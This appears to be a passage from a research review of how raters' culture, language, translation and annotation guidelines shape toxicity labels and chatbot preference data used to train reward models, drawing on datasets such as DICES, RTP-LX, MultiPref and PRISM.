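Larger panels of raters reduce the effect of chance. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The 173 raters lived in the United States and India. They looked for misinformation and political bias as well as harmful content and hatred, so "unsafe" is broader here than "toxic".

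DICES has a second part, in which 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues focused their analysis on that part because its raters were better balanced by age and ethnicity, but it can't show differences between countries.

The re-analysis by Saakyan and colleagues provides the most useful comparison of the American and Indian ratings. They estimate that a majority of Indians like those in the study would probably call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, compared with 127 for Americans, a difference of almost ten percentage points.

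### Culture compared with age, gender and ethnicity

Groups of raters from different countries may also differ in age, gender or ethnicity, and any of these could explain an apparent effect of culture. To separate these effects, Saakyan and colleagues needed datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They started with 1,062 records and found only eight such datasets. Four were D3CODE, CREHate, the 990 DICES conversations and the severity ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected in eight countries. The other four were PRISM (conversations with chatbots), NLPositionality (hate speech), and DIVE and CulturalFrames (both AI-generated images).

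For each dataset, they began with a model that accounted for how harmful each item seemed in general and how severe each rater tended to be. They then added the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Finally, they added each rater's cultural zone from the Inglehart–Welzel map. If culture had no effect beyond the demographics, the last step would not have improved the model.

It improved the model in six of the eight datasets, all but DIVE and NLPositionality. NLPositionality was unlikely to show an effect because 97% of its raters came from a single zone. These results are good evidence that age and gender alone do not explain the regional differences in D3CODE.

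Adding cultural zones to the model usually reduced the unexplained variation between raters only slightly, by 4.6% on average and by 4.8% in D3CODE. The largest reduction, 18.5%, was in CulturalFrames, but raters from each culture judged a separate set of images there, so differences between raters are harder to separate from differences between images. In the other datasets, nearly all the variation between raters remained even when the model included their age, gender and cultural zone.

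### Items that only one group considers unsafe

A small average difference could still change the labels of many items. To estimate how many, Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into four groups, by whether a country's values are more traditional or more secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They call an item *culturally sensitive* if exactly one group would probably rate it unsafe. A dataset without raters from that group would probably label the item as safe.

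They calculated a score for each item and group in four steps:

1. They turned each rating into "safe" or "unsafe". In most datasets, anything above the lowest point on the scale counted as unsafe.
2. They ignored any group with fewer than three ratings for the item, or whose raters were all of the same gender or age group. In some datasets they applied the same rule to ethnicity.
3. They estimated the probability that more than half of the people in each group would find the item unsafe. Before seeing any ratings, they treated every possible share from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
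4. They multiplied the probability for one group by the probabilities that each of the other groups would *not* have an unsafe majority.

An item is culturally sensitive if the result is above 0.5 for one group.

In one D3CODE comment, the writer asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters in the traditional, self-expression group rated it unsafe, and none of the eight in the secular, self-expression group did. Given these ratings, the probability of an unsafe majority is 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.984, in the traditional group and 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.002, in the secular group. Considering only these two groups, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

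Secular groups, not only traditional ones, object to some posts. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters in the secular, self-expression group judged that a post praising Uganda's fight against homosexuality was harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in the secular, survival group.

Across the six datasets that allowed the comparison, an average of 10.5% of items were culturally sensitive. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the average fell to 3.4%. The table shows the four datasets with the most usable items.

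| Dataset | Average number of raters per item | Culturally sensitive at 0.5 | Culturally sensitive at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 32 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES (United States and India) | 52 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 26 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| D3CODE | 30 | 10.9% | 3.4% |

The lower threshold, 0.5, is easy to reach. A comment scores 0.56 if five of eight raters in one group find it unsafe and three of eight in another group do. Even with no cultural difference, if exactly half of the people in each group find a comment unsafe, two panels of eight would pass the 0.5 threshold about 26% of the time by luck, and the 0.7 threshold about 7% of the time. Most items are less evenly balanced, so luck would affect them less. But the 10% figure was not compared against randomly mixed groups, as was done for CREHate, so it is unclear how much of it is luck.

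The DICES result is harder to attribute to chance. DICES had the most raters per item, and more than half of its culturally sensitive conversations remained at the higher threshold. It compared only two groups, which makes a high score easier to get. But of the 130 conversations that passed the lower threshold, 107 were rated unsafe only by the Indian group and 23 only by the American group. If the two groups had the same standards, chance would have produced a much more even split.

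### Why a small average difference can change many labels

The estimate that country accounts for 2.9% of the variance is compatible with the estimate that about a tenth of items are culturally sensitive, because the variance estimate concerns people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. It leaves out most disagreements about particular comments, such as the one about the Catholic Church, because they partly cancel out across thousands of comments.

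Majority voting can also turn small differences into opposite labels. Suppose 48% of people in one country and 53% in another find a comment offensive. Large panels would usually label it offensive in the second country but not in the first. Yet two people would agree about half the time, whether they came from the same country or from different ones. This happens only with comments that closely divide opinion, and D3CODE contains many of them because the team looked for them.

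Chance explains some of the remaining gap. In CREHate, nationality added two points of disagreement for an average pair of countries and seven for the most distant pair. In DICES, 7.5% of conversations passed the higher threshold. These figures suggest that the rater's country probably decides the label for a few percent of items in English datasets like these, rather than a tenth.

A few percent may still matter for a reward model, because the disagreement is spread unevenly. Regions disagreed more about comments that mention social groups than about other comments, and countries disagreed more about posts that contained local references. A reward model trained on one country's labels could therefore be accurate overall but wrong unusually often about religion, sexuality or local slurs.

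### Language models as substitutes for raters

Recruiting people in dozens of countries is expensive, so developers might prefer to ask a language model how people in each country would judge a comment. Lee and colleagues tried this with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its answers matched American labels for 80.6% of posts and Singaporean labels for 74.7%. When they asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", the match with Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

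Saakyan and colleagues tested newer models on items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES. They trained two models on human ratings and gave two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, a description of the four cultural groups. Each model had to predict whether each group would call an item unsafe. The models did better on CREHate and DICES than a program that always answers "unsafe". On D3CODE, the only one of the three with raters from all four groups, they did not reliably beat it. All four models were small or inexpensive, and much stronger ones now exist, so the results don't rule out that a language model could make these predictions reliably.

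The trained models were slightly more useful for finding culturally sensitive comments to send to human raters. On a common measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the better model scored 0.72 at distinguishing these from comments that every group considered safe. Labeling every comment as sensitive would have scored 0.67. Models trained on D3CODE also did poorly at finding sensitive items in CREHate and DICES, so a developer would probably need new human ratings for each new kind of text.

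### English text, online raters and national labels

All of the text in D3CODE, CREHate and DICES is in English, so these experiments don't directly measure how people rate a Spanish comment like "Vete a fregar a otra parte". Davani and colleagues point out that English comments probably include few insults and political disputes specific to regions where people mostly speak other languages. Annotators in CREHate agreed less about local posts, which suggests that the differences would be larger for text that people write for readers in their own country.

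Raters may also have misunderstood comments without saying so. In D3CODE, participants could choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood English comments less well than the Vietnamese did. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or quicker to notice missing context. If so, the ratings from other regions include more guesses, and some of the apparent differences in what people find offensive are due to comprehension.

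The participants were not typical of their countries. An Egyptian who reads English well and takes online surveys may have more in common with Americans than most Egyptians do, which would make the countries look more alike than they are. Davani and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to reproduce the way companies usually collect labels for English text. Their results are therefore a better guide to how English-speaking annotators hired in Cairo would label text than to what Egyptians in general find offensive.

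Where people live is also an imperfect guide to their culture. In PRISM, Saakyan and colleagues predicted ratings slightly better from a rater's country of birth than from their country of residence, the only location D3CODE records. A national majority can also hide the views of the people a comment targets. CREHate includes a post from Singapore that calls the attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Most raters in Australia and Britain labeled it as hate, but most in Singapore did not. Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, and the country's label doesn't show whether any of the five Singaporeans who judged the post were Malay.

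## How translation and guidelines change toxicity labels

Developers of a multilingual toxicity reward need labels for comments in other languages as well as English. Collecting those labels creates four new ways for two countries' labels to differ, even if people in both would take offense at the same things.

All four could affect the label for "Vete a fregar a otra parte". A translator might render *fregar* as "bother" or "scrub". If the English guidelines ask whether a comment is "rude", a Spanish version might say *grosero* (coarse) or *maleducado* (bad-mannered), and the reply fits the second word better. A list of categories written for another country might cover threats, profanity and racism but have no category for a jibe about housework. An annotator who learned Spanish as a second language in Madrid may know only the "scrub" sense of *fregar* and misread a reply posted in Quito.

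### A dataset transcreated into 28 languages

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) built a toxicity dataset in 28 languages, starting with 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. That collection contains nearly 100,000 sentences from Reddit, each split into an opening (the prompt) and an ending. Half of the chosen prompts were openly toxic, and the other half were milder but had toxic endings.

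The prompts came from Reddit, a mostly American site, so literal translations would have filled the dataset with American references. Instead, the team hired one professional translator per language to transcreate the prompts, adapting them to the local culture. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington became Toussaint Louverture, a leader of the Haitian Revolution. The translators also saw how each sentence ended, which helped them keep its intent. They left some references alone, such as Donald Trump, and the team does not know how many prompts the translators adapted. This complicates comparisons between languages, because an insult to Louverture may not carry the same weight in Haiti as an insult to Washington does in the United States.

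Transcreation starts from English, so it can't supply insults and taboos that English lacks. The team therefore added 50 to 100 prompts for each of the other languages. These prompts had to concern the local culture, be hard to translate into English and contain no openly toxic words. In Thailand, criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences, so even "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" could lead a model to write something that offends Thai readers. An existing list of toxic words flagged about 24% of the toxic prompts, and its detection rate was about eight percentage points lower for the local prompts than for the transcreated ones.

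The Thai question is harmless in itself, but the answer could be harmful. When de Wynter and colleagues later asked language models to label the prompts, they adapted the annotators' rubric and told the models to consider whether a cut-off text could lead to a harmful ending. Annotators who read the prompts this way had to guess what would come next, which gave them another reason to disagree.

Three professional annotators per language, none of whom had worked on the translations, rated every prompt. They rated overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven specific harms, such as insults and violence, from 1 to 3. They also received a "uniform value system", a statement of values shared across all the languages. The team asked them to rely on their own judgment and consult this statement only when in doubt. Doubtful cases are often the ones on which local norms differ, so the shared values may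 have hidden some cultural differences. Measuring that effect would require a second set of labels from annotators who had not seen the statement.

In RTP-LX, annotators within a language agreed fairly well, with an average weighted kappa of 0.62 ± 0.2. (Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2.) Agreement among people from the same region in D3CODE was far lower, at 0.09 to 0.14, although the two studies used different statistics. Training and detailed guidelines may have helped the RTP-LX annotators, but their material was also easier. It included endings that the translators wrote to be harmless, while many of the D3CODE comments were borderline.

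A kappa of 0.62 also does not measure whether Thai and Finnish annotators agree with each other, and it does not cover every country where people speak a language. The Spanish part of RTP-LX focuses on Spain, so it would probably record only how people there understand *fregar*.

### The same prompts labeled in 38 locales

RTP-LX has since grown. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) uses 200 of its prompts to compare labels across 38 locales. For each prompt in the 37 non-English locales, it takes the median of the three local ratings as the gold label and compares it with the English gold label, giving 7,400 pairs.

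The toxicity labels differed in 54% of pairs, but by two or more levels in only 17%. Agreement with the English labels ranged from 23% of prompts in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese.

| Judgment | Levels | Same label as English | Two or more levels apart | Average difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 5 | 45.7% | 16.7% | −0.27 |
| Insult | 3 | 65.5% | 14.9% | +0.08 |
| Bias | 3 | 72.9% | 13.0% | +0.07 |
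| Identity attack | 3 | 74.0% | 12.0% | +0.09 |
| Violence | 3 | 86.4% | 5.8% | +0.09 |
| Microaggression | 3 | 89.6% | 4.8% | +0.15 |
| Sexual content | 3 | 89.7% | 3.9% | +0.07 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 97.6% | 1.3% | +0.03 |

Toxicity has the lowest agreement partly because its five-level scale leaves more room for small differences. The last column shows that, on average, annotators in other locales rated the prompts as *less* toxic than the English annotators did but found slightly *more* of every specific harm. This is harder to explain, because if people elsewhere were simply harder to offend, all eight differences should be negative.

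The English annotators may have been unusually strict about overall toxicity. Each of the 7,400 pairs includes one of the same 200 English labels, so these three annotators' habits affect the comparison with all 37 locales. The low figure for Slovak could likewise reflect three unusual annotators rather than a difference between Slovaks and English speakers.

Chance can also make labels differ between countries when panels are this small. Suppose that for one prompt, a quarter of annotators in every country would answer 3, half would answer 4 and a quarter would answer 5. The median of a three-person panel would be 4 about 69% of the time, 3 about 16% of the time and 5 about 16% of the time. Panels from two countries would give different labels 48% of the time, even though the countries hold identical opinions. The labels would be two levels apart only 5% of the time.

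Chance could explain both figures if opinions within each country were more spread out. For example, if 10% of annotators chose 1, 20% chose 2, 40% chose 3, 20% chose 4 and 10% chose 5, two panels would differ 61% of the time and be at least two levels apart 16% of the time. The kappa of 0.62 suggests that annotators usually agreed more closely than this, but it is an average across all eight judgments and is not specific to these 200 prompts.

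Much of the 54% could therefore be noise. The 17% is better evidence that the panels applied different standards, though three people are too few to show that their countries do. The comparison doesn't correct for chance, and RTP-LX has only one panel per locale, so its labels can't show how often a second Slovak panel would disagree with the first. Researchers could estimate the noise from the three individual ratings, which the dataset includes. The CREHate paper measured this kind of noise directly in its own dataset by comparing randomly mixed panels.

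The local labels are also hard for language models to predict. Šuppa and Kopčan tested models that return a probability for each possible label. On their scale, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the overall frequency of each label in that locale scores 0. Across all eight judgments, the best model scored 0.071, and several scored below 0. The models may know little about local norms, or the labels may be too noisy for any model to predict well.

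### Machine translation and toxicity scores

Translation can change a program's toxicity scores as well as people's ratings. The developers of one multilingual language model translated English sentences with harmless openings into 13 other languages and kept the first half of each translation. Perspective flagged more of these openings as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. Word order may be one reason, because an insult at the end of an English sentence can move to the first half of its Korean translation. Perspective may also have scored some languages more harshly than others.

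Translating comments into English can also cause problems. Kobellarz and Silva (2022), in *Should We Translate?*, collected Portuguese comments from two Brazilian news sites during a politically polarized period and translated them into English. They compared Perspective's scores for both versions with human labels and concluded that keeping the comments in Portuguese was better.

Newer systems are affected too. To check their results in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had GPT-4o judge chatbot answers in Igbo and Swahili, then judge the same answers again after machine translation into English. GPT-4o judged whether each answer helped with a harmful request, which is different from toxicity, but the method would work for both.

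The answers came from two experiments. The first varied the language of the request, and the two labels matched for 72% of the Igbo answers and 83% of the Swahili ones. Translation tended to shift labels toward harmful. Among the 163 Igbo answers, 31 changed from safe to harmful in English and 14 from harmful to safe, which raised the harmful share from 47% to 57%. The harmful share of Swahili answers rose from 51% to 59%. The second experiment told models which language to answer in. Igbo answers were again labeled harmful more often in English, but Swahili answers were not.

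Most of the changes involved borderline answers. GPT-4o rated answers on a five-point scale, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. With a cutoff of 4 or 5, the labels for the original and translated answers matched about 90% to 95% of the time. Nawal and colleagues had no human labels for Igbo or Swahili, so it is unclear which version GPT-4o judged more accurately. It may have missed harmful content in Igbo, or the translation may have made vague answers sound more specific.

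Translating text before scoring it often works, although these results seem to argue against it. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) used 17 languages to compare classifying comments in their original language with translating them into English and using an English classifier. They measured how often each approach scored a randomly chosen comment that human annotators had labeled toxic above a randomly chosen one labeled non-toxic.

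Translating text before classifying it worked better than classifying the original in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, such as social media posts instead of video comments. Translation did better in only three of seven languages when that classifier had been trained on the same dataset it was tested on. Bell and colleagues chose the best version of each approach after seeing the results. This may have favored translation, which had more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from. But when they used the same classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

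This is compatible with the evidence that translation shifts scores. If translation raised every comment's score by the same amount, toxic comments would still rank above harmless ones, and the measure used by Bell and colleagues would not change. But a developer who removes every comment above a fixed score would remove many more. The results also average over thousands of comments, so an English classifier can do well overall and still miss a comment like the one with *fregar*, whose toxicity disappears in translation.

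Translation helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems. It is therefore least useful in languages with few classifiers of their own, where it is needed most. Language models can also refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves those comments without a score.

Human annotators can check translated text before it enters a dataset. *GAHD*, a German hate speech dataset, includes 3,996 examples that German annotators labeled after they were machine-translated from English. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) explains that Google Translate left some English slurs untranslated, and the annotators accepted those examples because Germans use the same slurs. An automatic quality check might have rejected them as bad translations.

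### The wording and language of guidelines

If people disagree because they understand "offensive" differently, a shared definition should reduce their disagreement. Davani and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants in 21 countries a definition of extremely offensive language. The definition covered profanity and very rude or vulgar language that people use "in order to insult a targeted individual or group".

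The F statistic measures how much regional averages differ relative to the variation among participants, and would be close to 1 if the regions did not differ. It was 18.95 among participants who were not given the definition and 15.22 among those who were, so regional differences were smaller with the definition but still unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that the definition caused the reduction is weak. By a rough calculation, two halves of a sample like this one would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time even if both received the same instructions. The F statistic can also fall when people within each region disagree more, even if the regions are no closer together. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so participants still had to decide for themselves what counted as slightly or moderately offensive.

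A small German experiment suggests that definitions can change labels without making people agree. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed 56 internet users 20 German tweets about refugees. They randomly chose 25 participants to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. All participants said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was.

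Participants who saw a definition from Twitter's rules on what users may not post wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who did not. The two groups' answers about hate speech and offensiveness did not differ significantly. The definition probably affected answers about bans because it came from rules about what to prohibit. Participants who saw it gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and bans 96% of the time.

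Agreement remained poor for every question, with or without the definition. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had reached only 0.38 when they labeled tweets.

The two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worst. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.90 between the groups. If this holds more widely, guidelines may matter less for reward models that learn from choices between two answers than for classifiers that learn from yes-or-no labels. A stricter definition can turn many "no" labels into "yes" without changing which of two answers is worse.

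Guidelines can also alert annotators to particular mistakes. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) cites a 2019 experiment in which making annotators aware of their own racial bias reduced its effect on their labels. That bias may have come from misunderstanding what the writers meant. If so, the warning helped annotators read the text more accurately and did not need to change their values.

These experiments all varied the content of the guidelines. A search found no experiment with human annotators that varied only the language of the guidelines. Such an experiment could recruit bilingual annotators from one city, give them all the same comments, and randomly assign each person guidelines in one of their two languages.

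Existing projects change several things at once. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) used guidelines written in English, French and Modern Standard Arabic, and native speakers labeled tweets in each language. If the Arabic labels differed from the French ones, the cause could be the guidelines, the tweets or the annotators.

In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), three groups of students labeled tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish using translations of one set of guidelines. They trained together and discussed local insults, such as the Urdu word for "dog", to develop a common understanding of hate speech. All three groups also labeled 510 tweets in English translation. These steps are a sensible way to produce consistent labels, but the joint training makes the study a poor test of whether the groups would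 have agreed without it.

There is some evidence that translating a task's instructions and answer options can lower language models' scores. Šuppa and Kopčan used a language model to translate both from English into eight languages, but left the text to be judged unchanged. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, scores fell by an average of 0.022, and by 0.039 in languages with little web text. No native speaker checked the translations, so poor wording may explain part of the drop. On another task, recognizing what a user wants, translating the instructions made no clear difference as long as the option names stayed in English.

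### Imported categories and second-language raters

Even a perfect translation of the guidelines would keep their categories. The seven specific harms in RTP-LX resemble those in Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft moderation service. One of the seven is microaggression, which the guidelines illustrate with the question "where are you really from?" and a remark that having many Asian classmates will raise the grading curve. Both examples would be familiar to American students, but annotators elsewhere may find it harder to recognize local equivalents.

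None of the seven harms covers disrespect for a monarch or a religion as such. A Thai annotator who objected to a prompt about the royal family could record it as an insult or as bias, or only give it a higher toxicity rating. Another annotator with the same objection might choose differently, and the dataset would then show them disagreeing about categories even though they share the same norm. The severity survey in eight countries had a similar weakness.

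Reading in a second language can also affect labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes an experiment with English comments labeled for personal attacks. Models trained on native speakers' labels were more accurate and detected more of the attacks than models trained on non-native speakers' labels. Non-native speakers may have missed some insults, but they were also more likely to come from other countries, so the comparison does not separate the effects of language and culture.

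The same problem affects the experiments in which people from many countries rated English text. Davani and colleagues relied on participants to report their own English proficiency, and people may judge their proficiency by different standards.

Hiring native speakers reduces this risk if the workers really are native speakers and read the original text. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and wrote the guidelines in the language of the tweets, partly to keep out unqualified workers. It still checked the labels for inconsistencies that might mean a worker had machine-translated the tweets. In that case, the dataset would record a judgment of the translation as a native speaker's judgment of the original.

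## Preference data collected from people in many countries

The labels discussed so far each describe a single text. Most reward models are trained on people's choices between answers, which depend not only on toxicity but also on helpfulness, tone, length and whether an answer refuses the request. Xu and Jurgens note that ratings and choices capture related but distinct judgments.

Preference judgments are also relative, so an annotator who sees two insulting answers still has to pick one, and the dataset records it as the winner. *Preference learning in shades of gray* includes a pair in which both answers are problematic, and the reward model scores the less harmful one higher. Toxicity labels could have marked both as unacceptable.

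People can favor a trait in one dataset and disfavor it in another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) uses kappa to measure how well the more offensive answer in each pair matches the one people chose. Kappa was −0.70 in MultiPref, a set of annotated chatbot answers, and −0.43 in PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries. It was +0.74 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. If the answers appeared in random order, these values mean that the more offensive one won roughly 15%, 29% and 87% of the time, respectively.

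When arena visitors vote for an offensive answer, it is more likely because they asked for something crude than because they enjoy being insulted. Refusals won about 13% of the time in the arena data, compared with about 59% in MultiPref. A reward model trained on the arena votes could learn to favor offensive answers for reasons that have little to do with culture.

### Why people disagree about two answers

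Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied annotator disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so.

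The team read samples of these split pairs and sorted the causes into ten types, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
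| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The refusal rows overlap because two of them give a reason for refusing and the other two describe the pair. If we count only the rows that describe the pair, about 25% of split pairs in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2 involved refusals. The requests may explain the gap, since some of MultiPref's come from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmlessness.

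Most refusal disputes in MultiPref were about *how* to refuse. For example, one user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer was that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other was that the user's assumption was wrong. An annotator labeling toxicity would probably label both answers non-toxic, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot should correct its users.

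These shares come from small samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also didn't compare countries. But if length alone plays a part in about two-fifths of disagreements, different choices by annotators in two countries are weak evidence that they disagree about what is offensive.

Ideally, a reward model is less confident when people disagree. To test whether this happens, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on a small Llama model and measured the probability each one assigned to the answer it scored higher. The model trained on MultiPref's majority votes assigned that answer an average probability of 79% when no annotator had opposed the majority's choice, 80% when annotators had disagreed, and 82% when each answer had an annotator who strongly preferred it.

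Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%. The reward model became less confident about everything but no better at distinguishing split votes from agreed ones. In HelpSteer2, the majority-trained model was slightly less confident about split pairs (72% versus 75%).

The team also tried using a small gap between two scores as a warning that people might disagree. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, this method scored 0.46 in MultiPref. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer reached 0.62 and matched annotators' choices as often as before, but it would still miss many disputed answers.

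Language models used as judges were no better at detecting disagreement among annotators. In MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge favored the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, with the rest tied. A developer who used this judge to label preference pairs would resolve many disputes about refusals in favor of compliance.

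### PRISM and its 1,500 participants

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) linked ratings of chatbots to detailed information about the raters. The team recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the team ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to keep the regions similar in size. Even so, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and well educated.

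The team asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 chatbots answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-rated chatbot. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The team told the chatbots to answer in at most 50 words so that length would matter less.

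People's backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Of the tested links between topics and personal characteristics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people of different backgrounds asked many of the same questions.

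Chatbot rankings varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. These are the largest shifts among 21 chatbots, so some may be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 participants, the groups' preferences were spread fairly evenly among the top ten chatbots. The regional samples outside Britain and the United States were also small, because those two countries supplied at least 600 of the 1,500 participants.

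Refusals lowered an answer's score more than phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did. Longer answers scored higher, even under the word limit. Together with formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

No chatbot was the favorite of a majority. The one Americans chose most often had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it was among the four opening answers, compared with 25% by chance. The team also simulated having small panels of Americans pick one chatbot for everyone. Panels of 100 White people seemed to pick chatbots that suited the whole population better than those picked by representative panels, but non-White people were worse off. A developer who judges a pooled reward by average satisfaction could similarly miss that people in some countries are worse off.

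PRISM has a serious weakness for comparing groups because, as Saakyan and colleagues point out, each person rated only their own conversations. Suppose Kenyans mostly ask about elections and Chileans about recipes. If a cautious chatbot scores badly in Kenya, the reason may be that Kenyans dislike caution or that the chatbot refuses to discuss elections. The same problem affects Saakyan and colleagues' finding that cultural zones have an influence in PRISM.

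Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing chatbots only among participants who had held equal numbers of each kind of conversation. They also found clusters of nearly identical questions. For example, fourteen people, seven of them religious and seven not, asked whether God exists. People still preferred different answers when the question was the same, so topics don't explain all the variation. But these overlaps arose by accident and are a poor substitute for giving everyone the same questions.

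The PRISM team estimated that only 0.06% of the data was toxic, even though it had also encouraged people to raise controversial subjects. The ratings are therefore better evidence about how people want chatbots to discuss abortion or religion than about which insults they would tolerate.

### Community Alignment and the answers people never see

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, the survey used the same 60 everyday requests, such as a toast for an ex-boyfriend's wedding or help talking to one's mother. Professional translators put most of the requests and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half of the Indian participants read them in English.

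Each person saw 20 requests, each with four answers. Two answers expressed opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. For 70% of the requests, the opposing values came from one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

People within each country varied widely in the values they preferred, but the five countries looked similar to one another. The axes that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them here. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because their requests were mundane, while the survey covers matters such as God, abortion and national pride. A country's position on those axes seems to be a poor predictor of the answers its people want to ordinary questions.

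That comparison leaves out every choice of the default answer, which is what the model would have written anyway. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so people in these countries did differ in how much they liked it. Differences in values may explain part of this gap, but the team generated the default answer separately from the other three, and people may have been reacting to its style.

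The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner of the map. People varied much more, and only 41% of them had scores at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest scores among the models. The 41% probably understates how many people are content with what models write, because people's scores exclude the times they chose the default answer. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers than they did in English.

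This uniformity limits what a reward model can learn, because annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose the user who wants a retort to the woman pestering him receives two polite requests to be left alone. Annotators in Quito and Madrid might well agree on the better one, and the dataset would not record their disagreement about *fregar*. Developers usually generate the candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. When the team did this, on average only 15% of the sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

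Zhang, Milli and colleagues got more varied answers from a model by asking it to write four at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test whether variety among the answers mattered for training, researchers took questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the answer that best expressed a given value, such as traditionalism. They then trained Llama models on those choices and had GPT-4o compare the new answers with the original model's. After training on PRISM's own answers with one common method, the larger Llama gave the more traditional answer in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. After training on deliberately varied answers from a single model, it did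 so in 82%. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, the test measures what a model can learn from the data, not whether people would like the outcome.

The team used this kind of sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can measure disagreement about a single prompt.

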